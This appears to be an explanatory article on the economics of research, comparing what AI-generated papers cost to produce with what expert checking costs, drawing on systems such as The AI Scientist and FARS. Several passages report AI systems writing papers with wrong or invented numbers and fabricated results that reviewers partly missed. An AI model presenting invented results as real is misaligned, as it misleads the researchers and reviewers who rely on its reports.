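# The cost of verifying a research result compared with the cost of generating it

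## What is being compared

The cost of generating a research result is what it takes to produce the result and write it up. The cost of verifying it is what it then takes someone else to find out whether it is right. For most of the history of science, both costs consisted largely of expert labour, and writing a paper took enough of it to deter many weak papers. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, describes the cost of writing a paper as a rough filter. Peer reviewers, the scientists whom journals ask to judge a paper before publication, could assume that the author of a plausible manuscript had put time and expertise into it.

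AI systems can now take a project from idea to finished manuscript in hours, for between tens of dollars and about a thousand. Ma argues that the cost of checking has not fallen as much. The size of the gap depends on what counts as a check, whose time it takes and how sure the checker wants to be.

### The two costs

Generation cost means everything spent to produce one result or paper: model usage, computer time, human set-up, and a share of the failed attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory uses an AI system to write papers. Each run costs $20, but only one in five produces a finished paper, so each finished paper takes $100 of runs. Staff spent $4,000 setting up the system and will use it for 100 papers, which adds $40 per paper and brings the generation cost to $140. The marginal cost, which is the extra cost of producing one more paper, is $100. The $20 figure is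 the easiest to advertise, but it excludes failed runs and set-up.

Verification cost is everything one checker spends to decide, at a stated level of confidence, whether a result holds. If an expert whose time costs $120 an hour needs six hours to check one of the laboratory's papers, the verification cost is $720. The cost ratio is verification cost divided by generation cost for the same result in the same unit, which here is about 5. Checking has set-up costs too. Someone who re-runs a paper's code may need a day to install the right software but only an hour for each further run, so a first check can cost much more than a repeat.

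The two costs also fall on different people and a different number of times. As Ma points out, an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it must reconstruct that structure from the prose. Three referees at $720 each spend $2,160 on one $140 paper, and a later researcher who does not want to rely on their verdict adds a further checking cost. Extra work by the author therefore becomes more worthwhile as more people check the paper. If five extra hours of the author's work save each checker two hours, they save time overall once at least three people check the paper.

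### Dollars, expert hours and elapsed time

The figures above convert expert time into dollars by multiplying hours by a wage. This works when a buyer can pay for more of that time, but it works badly for a topic that a dozen people in the world understand, or for referees who review without pay and can decline.

Elapsed time is even harder to convert. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) covers AI systems that design and test data systems such as key-value stores, a simple kind of database. Each design has to run under many combinations of workload, number of parallel threads and simulated failure, so one round of improvement can take hours and a research campaign can take weeks. Little of that time need involve human work. In an opinion piece, Monperrus describes the mismatch as one of speed, since an AI drafts fifty papers in the few hours a careful reader takes to evaluate one.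 He meant these numbers as an illustration and did not measure them, but at those rates the backlog of papers would grow even if every reader worked for free.

Any single total therefore rests on an exchange rate that somebody chose. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), which compares ways of having AI models propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems, makes the rate explicit. Its expected cost per solved problem is

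K = (T + λV) / A

where T is the amount of text generated per problem, counted in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), V is the number of calls to a checker, A is the share of problems solved, and λ is the price of one checker call in tokens. Take two invented methods that each solve half the problems. One generates 10,000 tokens and makes four calls; the other generates 30,000 tokens and makes one. At λ = 1,000 the method with four calls is cheaper, at 28,000 tokens per solved problem against 62,000. At λ = 10,000 it is dearer, at 100,000 against 80,000. Nothing about the methods has changed except the price of a check.

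*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) instead converts waiting time into money. It models the cost of verifying a task as w × t / S, where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome is known, and S is the expert's stock of experience. The time t is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because an experienced expert can anticipate an outcome without waiting for it, but it also raises the wage. If the wage rises faster than experience, verification becomes quicker but more expensive. Catalini and colleagues justify charging for the whole wait by arguing that the verifier remains responsible for an undetected error throughout. That seems right for an investor, but it probably overstates the cost for a scientist who can do other work while an experiment runs. This is a reason to report elapsed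 time separately from dollars and hours worked.

### Depth of check

A verification cost is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the depth of the check, meaning how much the checker tested. For example, an invented paper claims that a new way of training a program to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays raises the program's accuracy from 85% to 90% on images from one hospital. A checker could test this claim at five depths.

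| Depth of check | What the checker does | A fault this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Reads the paper and works through its reasoning and tables | Percentages that do not fit the number of test images |
| The code and logs | Reads the program and the records of its runs | Twelve runs, of which the paper reports only the best |
| A re-run (re-execution) | Runs the authors' code on the authors' images | An accuracy of 87% where the paper reports 90% |
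| An independent rebuild (reimplementation) | Writes the method afresh from its description, without the authors' code, and runs it | A gain that comes from a detail the paper never mentions |
| New data (replication) | Collects X-rays at other hospitals and tests the claim on them | A program that recognises one hospital's scanner rather than the disease |

A deeper check does not always include the shallower ones. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that generated code may run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm. If that happened in the X-ray project, re-execution would return exactly 90% and the result would pass the check. Reading the code or rebuilding the method could have caught the fault. Deeper checks can also be harder to interpret. When a rebuild reaches only 86%, the original may be wrong, the description may be incomplete,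 or the checker may have made a mistake, and finding out which takes further work.

The depth of a review does not alone determine how much reviewer time it takes. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), an economic model of peer review, distinguishes a review's intensity from its verification load, which is the reviewer time it uses. A broad project can take more reviewer time than a narrow one even when the reviewer examines it less deeply. Reading a ninety-page proof may take weeks, while re-running a short script may take a minute.

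### Is it easier to check than to find?

Filling in a sudoku grid can take an hour, but confirming a filled grid takes a minute, because it only requires checking that every row, column and box contains each digit once. In computer science, the class NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, where "quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The class P contains those for which a solution is also quick to find. Every problem in P is also in NP, as Bonato (2018) explains in an introduction that uses sudoku as its example, because anyone who can find the answer quickly can also check one quickly. The famous P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

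The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, extends the idea to everyday and scientific tasks under the name "asymmetry of verification". Engineers take years to write a website with the functions of Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and some ideas take much longer to verify than to propose. A diet of bison and broccoli can be proposed in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

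The diet fits the opposite intuition, known as Brandolini's law or the bullshit asymmetry principle, that refuting nonsense takes "an order of magnitude" more energy than producing it. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini formulated it in January 2013, and it spread after a photo of a slide from his May 2014 talk appeared on Twitter, according to an account reproduced in the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019). He came up with it after watching politicians and journalists attack each other on television, and had no data to support it.

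*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a rough measurement, for news rather than science. Seven AI models wrote false or misleading news-style articles, and an AI agent, a model that works through a long task by itself with tools such as web search, checked the claims. An article cost 1.45 US cents to generate on average and 17.86 cents to check, a cost ratio of 12.4. Search fees made up about two thirds of the checking cost. Brandolini's order of magnitude looks like a good guess, although the ratio ranged from 3.6 to 169 depending on which model wrote the article. Nearly all of that variation came from the cost of writing, which ran from 0.13 to 4.34 cents, while the cost of checking stayed between about 15 and 22 cents. So a high ratio may only mean that the article was cheap to write. The agent could not always reach a verdict, because it searched only public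 sources and some claims needed an expert or unpublished data.

Both intuitions can be right because they concern different objects. A completed sudoku can be checked against short, agreed rules using only the grid, so it doesn't matter who filled it in or how. Similarly, NP is defined to include only problems whose solutions come with evidence that can be checked quickly. A mathematical proof written for a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that mechanically checks every step, comes close to meeting the same condition. An ordinary research paper, however, reports work that the reader did not see. The sentence "accuracy rose to 90%" looks the same whether the researchers ran the experiment properly, ran it with a fault, or never ran it. To tell these cases apart, the checker needs evidence from outside the text and may have to repeat part of the work to get it.

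The intuitions also differ in what they compare checking with. The sudoku player compares it with finding a correct answer, and Brandolini compares it with making any claim, correct or not. In the invented laboratory, suppose that one finished paper in ten is right. Each paper costs $140 to write, so the laboratory spends $1,400 on average to produce a correct one. A check costs $720, which is about five times the cost of writing a paper and about half the cost of producing a correct one.

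### The cost of one correct result

The laboratory does not know which of the ten papers is correct, so it has to pay to check the others as well. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest formula for repeated attempts, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If a model solves a problem one time in four, a correct solution takes four attempts on average. The formula includes only the cost of the attempts, which suits test questions because their answers are already known. Research has no answer key, so recognising a success also costs money.

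Let g be the generation cost, v the verification cost, q the share of finished results that are right, and s the chance that a right result passes the check. A batch of N results costs N × (g + v) to produce and check. Of these, N × q are right, and N × q × s are right and pass. Dividing the spending by that number gives

cost per confirmed correct result = (g + v) / (q × s)

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a mathematical model of AI-driven discovery, derives the same relation by calculating how many discoveries a fixed budget buys. It counts only results that are both new and valid, so a system that keeps rediscovering known facts has a lower q than its accuracy suggests. It also assumes that every candidate is checked. If a cheap filter first selects the promising ones, the answer depends on how good the filter is, and there is no general formula.

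With the invented values g = $140, v = $720, q = 0.1 and s = 0.9, the cost is $860 / 0.09, or about $9,560. If generation were free, the cost would still be $8,000. Halving the verification cost would reduce the total to about $5,560, and doubling the share of right results would reduce it to about $4,780. When verification makes up most of the cost, a generator that is right more often saves much more than cheaper generation does.

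So far the example has ignored the wrong results that pass. Suppose the check passes 20% of them, which makes its detection rate (the share of flawed papers that it flags) 80%. Out of 100 papers, 9 of the 10 right ones and 18 of the 90 wrong ones pass, so two thirds of the papers that pass are wrong. The cost per confirmed result, which is total spending divided by the number of results that pass, is $86,000 / 27, or about $3,190. This is far below $9,560 only because it counts the 18 wrong papers as successes. A check that passed everything would lower it to $860, so the figure is useful only alongside the check's error rates.

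*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the underlying rule. A check multiplies the odds that a result is right by the rate at which it passes right results divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. Here the odds start at 1 to 9, the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and the odds after the check are 1 to 2. The starting odds matter as much as the quality of the check. Avestimehr and colleagues describe a resulting "contamination trap", in which new valid results become rarer as a system exhausts the easy discoveries, and a once-tolerable rate of false passes lets through far more wrong results than right ones. If only one paper in a hundred were right, the same check would pass 22 wrong papers for every right one.

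A second check of the same quality, applied to the 27 papers that passed, would multiply the odds by 4.5 again. About 8 right papers and 3 to 4 wrong ones would remain, so 69% would be right, at a cost of roughly $13,000 per right paper. This holds only if the two checks err independently, as Aksu's rule requires. A second referee with the same training, or a second copy of the same AI model, may well pass the same wrong papers, and the extra $19,440 of checking would then improve the odds much less.

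## What an AI-generated paper costs to produce

The costs that developers publish for AI-written papers mostly cover model usage. Including labour can raise the cost of a paper from $6 to $92.

### The AI Scientist

In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code to test them, writes up the results and reviews its own paper. Sakana put the cost at about $15 a paper. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested it on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They had to supply a working experiment for the system to modify and two starting ideas, and the system added ten more. Five of the twelve ideas failed because of coding errors the system could not fix. The other seven each led to a manuscript of six to eight pages. OpenAI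 charged $42 for the model usage, or $6 per manuscript.

That $6 includes a share of the cost of the five failures, which is unusual for a published price. It excludes computer time, which cost little because the experiments used a modest set of film ratings and ran on ordinary processors. It also excludes labour, which is a much larger cost. Installing the system took about 5 hours, writing the experiment took 15, and the group spent about 10 more on starting ideas, reviewing outputs and refining results. An undergraduate did most of this work. Beel and colleagues exclude the installation and report about 3.5 hours per manuscript. At an assumed student wage of $20 an hour, all 30 hours cost $600, which brings the total to $642, or about $92 per manuscript. A second batch built on the same experiment could skip the 20 hours of installation and experiment writing, and would cost about $35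 per manuscript.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes a later version that can write its experiments from scratch. The system explores many variants of an experiment in a branching search, and each step can run for up to an hour. The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored highly enough for acceptance. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports that the system produced a passable paper within 15 hours, and that Jeff Clune, one of the developers, estimated the cost at around $140. (The match with the invented laboratory's $140 is a coincidence.) The article does not break down the estimate, so it may not include computer time.

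The $140 estimate probably leaves out the cost of selection. People picked the most promising outputs at every stage, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a greater total cost. If each of the three submissions cost $140, getting one accepted paper took $420 of runs, not counting anything the team discarded earlier. One of the selection criteria was whether the code correctly implemented the idea, and the $140 doesn't include the cost of that verification work.

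### Papers timed in hours

Other producers have reported time instead of money. The finance professors Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov generated 380 papers in roughly 12 hours, or less than two minutes per paper, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. But much of the work came earlier. They had tested more than 30,000 signals from company accounts that might predict which stocks would do well, compared them with 200 patterns already in the literature and kept 95. Velikov had also built a website that turned the analysis of a signal into a standard report. A language model, Claude Opus 4.1, then named each signal and wrote four papers about it, each with a different explanation.

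The 380 papers therefore contain 95 empirical results, and the search rejected more than 300 signals for each one. Rejecting a signal takes little effort, because a computer can test it automatically on existing data. But readers need to know how many signals the search covered to judge any one paper, because a test at the usual 5% significance level would pass about 1,500 of 30,000 worthless signals by luck. Novy-Marx and Velikov disclosed the number, but a less scrupulous user of the same method could leave it out.

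In October 2026, the physicist Carlo Contaldi timed himself using an AI agent to study the growth of arXiv, the server on which many scientists post papers before journal review, and write a paper about it, *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026). A complete draft, with data, statistics, figures and text, took about 3.75 hours from his first question. The agent made 176 tool calls and spent about 80 minutes downloading data at the server's permitted rate, while the drafting went on in parallel. Contaldi estimates that the same analysis would have taken him at least a working week by conventional means.

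He also interacted with the agent about 60 times. If each interaction took him two minutes, he worked for two of the 3.75 hours, and an expert's time may then have cost more than the model did. The paper doesn't give a price for the model usage. The 3.75 hours end with the first complete draft on 22 October, but the paper is dated 27 October, so they exclude any checking and correction in between.

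The human figures in these comparisons are less certain than the AI figures, because nobody timed a person writing the same paper. Contaldi's figure of a working week is his own estimate. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American, thinks a graduate student might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. Beel and colleagues guess that a manuscript as weak as those they received would take an undergraduate 20 to 40 hours and an experienced researcher 10 to 20.

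*Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller production record. An agent wrote a four-page paper on a fast method for reconstructing maps of sea-surface temperature. The project took 13 hours and 52 minutes, including 78.7 seconds of computing for the experiments on an Apple laptop chip. More than half of the total time went on a first version that used artificial data, until a person told the agent to start again with real observations. In the second round, the agent's internal reviewers rejected its hypothesis twice and sent the agent back to the literature. People intervened four times in all. A cost estimate based only on the final successful pass would leave out most of this work.

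Elapsed time can also include waiting that costs nothing. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents in five runs worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before finishing a draft, without research advice from a person. One run spent a further 6.3 hours waiting for its model usage limits to reset.

### Model usage, computer time and development

Chen and colleagues report 1,625 model calls and 203.3 million tokens but no dollar cost, which can't be calculated from the token count alone. An agent resends much of the same text with every call, and providers charge less for text they have stored from an earlier call. Stored text made up 96.7% of the input in this project. *AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematical research into computer-checkable form, lists prices for the model Claude Opus 5 of $5 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million for stored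 text. At those rates, 203.3 million tokens would cost about $1,020 without the discount and about $130 with it, ignoring the higher price of text that the model writes. Chen and colleagues used a different model, so neither figure is what they paid.

Projects that train AI models have very different costs. In *Athanor* (2026), agents spent about four days on experiments in post-training, the further training that a language model receives after its initial training. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, accounted for $10,800 at a rental price of $3.49 per GPU-hour. Model usage cost roughly $1,070, or 9% of the total. The GPU cost depends on which hourly price is used. *AIProver* values an hour on an H100, a common data-centre GPU, at Amazon's list price of $6.88, although its developers used a shared cluster that does not charge in dollars. At that price, the GPUs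 in *Athanor* would cost about $21,300.

Human oversight can cost as much as computing. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project that used about 2,400 GPU-hours, or about $8,400 at $3.49 an hour. The agent was active for about a tenth of the ten weeks, and the rest was spent on training runs and waiting for computers. A person watched the agent for one to two hours a day during active phases. If every weekday counted as active, that adds up to 50 to 100 hours, or $6,000 to $12,000 at the invented laboratory's expert wage of $120 an hour. The paper does not claim that the agent was cheaper than a human researcher.

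When experiments are small, model usage again accounts for most of the cost. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), revising one existing paper through five rounds of automated feedback cost about $65, mostly for the model, and took about nine hours on one GPU.

These prices exclude the cost of developing the system. Sakana AI describes The AI Scientist as the product of a year and a half of work with two universities and a research institute, but gives no budget. If such a system cost $1 million to develop (an invented figure), this would add $1,000 per paper over 1,000 papers, or $10 per paper over 100,000. Outside users avoid this cost when the developer releases the code, as Sakana did, but adapting it takes work, as Beel's student found.

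### When only one paper in N is worth submitting

Let r be the cost of one complete run and h the cost of the human time spent deciding whether its paper is worth submitting. If one paper in N is good enough, then

cost per paper worth submitting = N × (r + h)

Clune's figure gives an r of $140. If an expert at $120 an hour needs half an hour to look over each paper, h is $60.

| Papers produced for each one worth submitting (N) | Runs | Selection | Total |
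|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140 | $60 | $200 |
| 3 | $420 | $180 | $600 |
| 10 | $1,400 | $600 | $2,000 |
| 100 | $14,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 |

A developer could truthfully advertise "$140 a paper" in every row.

Published values of N differ widely and mostly count ideas. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that tries to improve an existing paper's method. Its developers generated about ten ideas to get one that worked. People rejected some of the others, and the rest did not beat the original. They contrast this with another project, which counted 21 genuine innovations among some 5,000 ideas, or one in about 240.

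Multiplying $140 by 240 would overstate the bill, because a failed idea can cost less than a finished paper. Suppose the $140 consists of $5 for the idea, $60 for experiments and $75 for the write-up. A laboratory that generates ten ideas, runs experiments on the best four and writes up the best one spends $50 + $240 + $75 = $365, compared with $1,400 for ten complete runs. If an expert does the filtering, at 15 minutes per idea and an hour per experiment, the 6.5 hours of work add $780 and bring the total to $1,145. Human selection then accounts for about two thirds of the paper's cost. A language model could do the filtering for much less, though each good idea it wrongly rejected would raise N.

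### What falling model prices change

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price at which a model could reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives the example of a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, reaching that score cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

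The figure depends on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and answering an exam question doesn't involve the retries and dead ends of a research project.

Much of the cost of a paper would remain even if model usage became 13 times cheaper. In *Athanor*, if nothing else changed, the total would drop by 8%, from about $11,870 to $10,880. Computing hardware is getting cheaper too, but by Roodman and Bye's comparison the price of a fixed benchmark score has been falling six times faster. In the example where one paper in ten is worth submitting, if the whole $140 per run is model usage, a 13-fold fall would reduce it to about $11. The cost of a paper worth submitting would then fall from $2,000 to roughly $710, of which $600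 is the expert's time. Cheaper models would not reduce that $600 unless they also did the selection.

Researchers may also spend the savings on better papers. The price of a paper from The AI Scientist rose from about $15 in the first version to about $140 in the version published in *Nature*, although the two figures may not cover the same items. The later version uses stronger models and runs a longer search. Lu and colleagues found that their automated reviewer gave papers higher scores when the system ran more experiments or used newer models. A laboratory competing for conference places has a reason to keep paying for more experiments and newer models, so the price of a typical AI-written paper could stay level or rise even as the price of a fixed capability falls sharply.

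### Cheap papers and correct results

Four of the seven manuscripts that Beel and colleagues received contained wrong or invented numbers. At most three were free of such errors, so each of those cost at least $14 in model fees, not counting the work of identifying them. The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven, partly for the fair reason that they used a single small dataset, but it missed the most serious faults.

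One of those faults shows how selection can make matters worse. The system was testing a way to save energy by measuring a model's accuracy with fewer rounds of testing than the standard procedure uses. It was supposed to try several settings but used only one, and it never re-ran the standard procedure for comparison. The new method then appeared to outperform the standard one, which is impossible by design. A laboratory that picked the most impressive of its N papers would probably pick this one.

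Beel's tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current systems are much better. Velikov told Penn State that agents now write much better papers than his pipeline did. But prices do not measure this improvement, and conference acceptance measures it only loosely. The workshop that accepted the paper from The AI Scientist had a 70% acceptance rate, compared with 32% for the main conference, and Lu and colleagues judged that none of their three papers met the main conference's standard.

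Automatic checks during production remove some errors cheaply. Chen and colleagues had a program compare 77 numerical claims in their paper with the stored results, and all matched. This check rules out numbers that the model invented while writing but, like re-execution, it would miss a fault in the code. Reviewing agents had found one such fault earlier in the project, a date-handling error that made the paper's confidence intervals meaningless.

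In the finance papers, "correct" can apply to the data or to the explanation. The model wrote each explanation after the result was known, a practice called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). If all 95 patterns are real and each has only one true explanation, the explanation is wrong in at least 285 of the 380 papers, even though every table is right.

None of these producers measured what share of their finished papers are correct, so nobody can calculate the cost of a correct paper from their prices.

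## What it costs an expert to read and judge a paper

Checking whether a finished paper is correct usually starts with an expert reading it. A typical referee spends five or six hours on a review, and journals usually want two or three reviews. At the invented laboratory's wage of $120 an hour, the reviews cost between $1,200 and about $2,200 per paper.

### What a reviewer does

Ma divides verification into six tasks. They might go as follows for the invented chest X-ray paper, which claims that a new training method raises a program's accuracy from 85% to 90%.

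1. Find the central claims. In the abstract the authors promise "better detection of pneumonia", but in the results section they report five more points of accuracy on images from one hospital. The reviewer has to work out which claim they are defending.
2. Locate the evidence for each claim. The 90% is in a table, the description of the test images is in the methods section and the number of runs is in an appendix.
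3. Recover the assumptions, including unstated ones. The comparison is worthless if the same patients appear in both the training images and the test images, and the authors may not have mentioned this.
4. Check that the evidence supports the claims. With 200 test images, five percentage points are ten images, which could be luck.
5. Judge the methods. If 85% of the images show healthy lungs, a program that calls every image healthy also scores 85%, so accuracy is a poor measure here.
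6. Track the limitations, contradictions and open questions. On the last page the authors admit that every image came from one hospital, but they never narrow the claim in the abstract.

According to *AI for Auto-Research*, reviewers also check related work and write feedback that authors can act on. The hours that reviewers report in surveys therefore include some time not spent on verification.

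### Does validity take most of the effort?

Reviewers usually judge a paper's novelty, significance and validity (whether the evidence, methods and assumptions support the claims). Ma argues that validity often takes the most work to judge. An expert can form a first impression of novelty and significance from the abstract, a figure and general knowledge of the field, but judging validity involves nearly all six tasks.

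Ma blames the form of the paper, since readers have to reconstruct the argument from prose. Authors leave out assumptions that would be tedious to list and mention a limitation once without connecting it to the claims it weakens. An AI system may write such prose without having worked out an argument at all. He proposes that authors publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions alongside the paper.

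Ma does not time any of these tasks, so his argument needs evidence from elsewhere. *FARS* (Tang, Sun et al., 2026) collected 282 expert reviews of AI-generated papers and used a language model to sort the criticisms by topic. Reviewers criticised the experiments in 92.9% of the reviews, the soundness of the method in 63.1%, the results in 58.2% and the novelty in 37.6%. Most of the criticism therefore concerned validity, as Ma would expect. But the number of criticisms is a poor guide to how long reviewers spend on each topic, since a reviewer can notice in a minute that a paper uses only one dataset. Overall ratings also correlated more strongly with contribution scores (0.74) than with soundness scores (0.65).

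Ma goes further and writes that validity is "not intrinsically expensive to verify", only hard to verify in prose. The same reviews suggest that this claim is too strong. Reviewers most often complained that a paper tested its idea on too few datasets or in too few settings. They also complained about missing ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes) and weak baselines (the existing methods used for comparison). A clearer map of the argument would help a reviewer spot these gaps sooner, but somebody would still have to run the missing experiments to find out whether the paper's claim holds.

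### Hours and dollars per review

Publons, a service that records researchers' reviewing, reported in its 2018 *Global State of Peer Review* that the median review took five hours. It estimated that researchers write 13.7 million reviews a year, which comes to 68.5 million hours at five hours each. The actual total is probably higher, because the few reviewers who spend several days on a paper raise the average without changing the median.

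In *A billion-dollar donation* (2021), Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe reached a higher figure, estimating that reviewers worked over 100 million hours in 2020, assuming six hours per review. At academic salaries, reviewers' time was worth over $1.5 billion in the United States, over $600 million in China and close to $400 million in Britain. They consider these underestimates because their data cover only some of the world's journals. Conferences, which review most machine-learning papers, would add more. Both calculations rely on reviewers' own reports of their time, and the dollar figures put a price on work that journals mostly don't pay for.

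These surveys also predate reviewers' use of AI. In 74.5% of the reviews that Tang and colleagues collected, the reviewer reported using a language model, mainly to polish the text and summarise. The estimate of five or six hours may now be too high for a routine review.

At six hours each and $120 an hour, three reviews of a paper cost $2,160, as in the invented laboratory. If the reviewers are doctoral students whose time costs $40 an hour, the reviews cost $720. Papers that a journal rejects often go to another journal and need new reviews. If journals accept half the papers in each round, an accepted paper has gone through two rounds on average, which cost $4,320 at $120 an hour.

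The cost ratio depends much more on what the paper cost to generate.

| Paper | Generation cost | Cost ratio with three reviews at $2,160 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist in Beel's test, model usage only | $6 | 360 |
| The same, with the student's labour | $92 | 23 |
| Later version of The AI Scientist | $140 | 15 |
| FARS, including GPUs | $1,120 | 1.9 |

Editors used to save some of these hours by rejecting badly written papers early. Mathijs de Vaan of the University of California, Berkeley, found that poor writing goes with poorer research in papers that people write themselves. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that the relationship reverses in papers written with language models, where polished, complex prose often accompanies work that journals reject. Editors who can no longer sort papers by their prose have to send more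 of them for full review.

### Checking by the authors

Researchers who use AI also check its output before anyone else sees it. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. Codreanu told a journalist how much of the saved time goes to checking, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Among scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

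So 54% of these scientists spend at most a quarter of the saving and keep the rest. However, the figures are self-reported and cover every use of AI in research, not just writing papers. The survey also recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

You can't tell how thorough a check was from how long it took. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classifies researchers' descriptions of how they check AI-written code. Of these researchers, 52.8% described running the code and seeing that it produced no errors, only 19.4% described reading it, and 7.5% described comparing the output with an earlier or known result. A program that implements the wrong algorithm would pass the most common check as long as it ran without errors.

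In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests, and did so more often when the task required more expertise. The messages don't show any checking done outside the chat. Even so, a referee cannot assume that researchers who used AI on a paper have examined every part of it closely.

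### 166 papers and 282 reviews

No person worked on the papers from FARS (Fully Automated Research System) before the reviewers saw them. The company Analemma started the system's first public run on 12 February 2026, giving it nine topics in AI research and letting it explore beyond them. Separate agents proposed hypotheses, planned the experiments, ran them and wrote the papers. Analemma kept the weak papers and negative results instead of selecting the best.

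FARS produced 166 papers on 67 topics in 417 hours. Tang and colleagues, who include the system's developers, put the cost of GPUs and model usage at about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. That figure excludes development and depends on the price of computing. At *Athanor*'s price of $3.49 per GPU-hour, renting the system's 160 GPUs for the whole run would have cost about $233,000, which is more than the reported total. FARS averaged one paper every two and a half hours because it ran many projects at once, but a single study could take days.

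Analemma then advertised for volunteer reviewers. It received 583 applications and chose 88 people, 72 of whom had already reviewed more than 20 papers. Doctoral students were the largest group. The reviewers picked papers that matched their interests, with a limit of three reviewers per paper. Between 21 March and 12 April, 55 of them wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. That was 57% of the 498 reviews needed to give every paper three, and 26 papers received none. The reviewing period lasted about 23 days, compared with 17 days for the run that produced the papers.

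At six hours per review, the volunteers would have worked about 1,690 hours. Their time would be worth roughly $203,000 at $120 an hour, slightly more than it cost to generate all 166 papers, or $68,000 at $40 an hour. The actual hours could be lower because the papers were short. They could also be higher because Analemma required reviewers to check each paper's claims against the code, experiment logs and raw output it supplied, looking for eight kinds of integrity failure, such as invented citations and fabricated results.

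The reviewers rated papers from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The average rating per paper was 3.23, and no reviewer gave any paper more than a 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. The threshold was reached by 31% of the papers with one review, compared with 2% of those with two or three. Because no rating was above 6, a paper with more than one review could reach the threshold only if every reviewer gave it a 6. A venue that saves money by buying one review per paper may therefore accept many papers that a second reviewer would have rejected.

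The reviewers' ratings differed by four points or more on about a quarter of the papers that had at least two reviews. Such disagreement is not unusual. Tang and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two independent committees reached different accept-or-reject decisions on 23% of the papers.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system, gave 165 of the papers an average of 5.00, higher than the human reviewers' average. But it gave only 1.8% of them a 6 or more, whereas 11.4% of papers reached that level with the human reviewers. Its average was higher mainly because it rarely gave low scores, while people gave a 0 or a 2 in just over half of their reviews. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) reports that 75.7% of the automated scores for the first 103 papers fell between 5.0 and 6.0. Scores this close together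 do little to help an editor decide which papers deserve an expert's time.

The human scores have a weakness too, because Analemma designed the review and two of the named reviewers helped write the report on FARS. Any bias in the system's favour was evidently too weak to produce good scores.

### What the reviewers may have missed

Reviewers recorded a formal integrity violation in 47 of the 282 reviews. Those 47 reviews covered 39 papers, or 28% of the papers reviewed. The detection rate can't be calculated without an independent list of the faulty papers, but agreement between reviewers of the same paper gives a hint of it.

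When one reviewer flagged a paper, the others usually did not. The 47 flags fell on 39 of the 140 papers, which had two reviews each on average. That is close to the 42 or so papers expected if the flags had fallen on reviews at random, and well above the 23 or so expected if every reviewer of a faulty paper had flagged it. So some reviewers missed faults or others raised false alarms. One paper, on choosing which layers of a language model should use full attention, received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and only one of its three reviewers raised concerns about the records behind it.

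If none of the flags were false alarms and every reviewer had the same chance of catching a fault, the counts would fit a detection rate of roughly a quarter, though with so few flags this is a very rough estimate. Reviewers may also have noticed a fault but treated it as an ordinary weakness. They described at least one integrity problem in 44% of the reviews but recorded a violation in only 16.7%.

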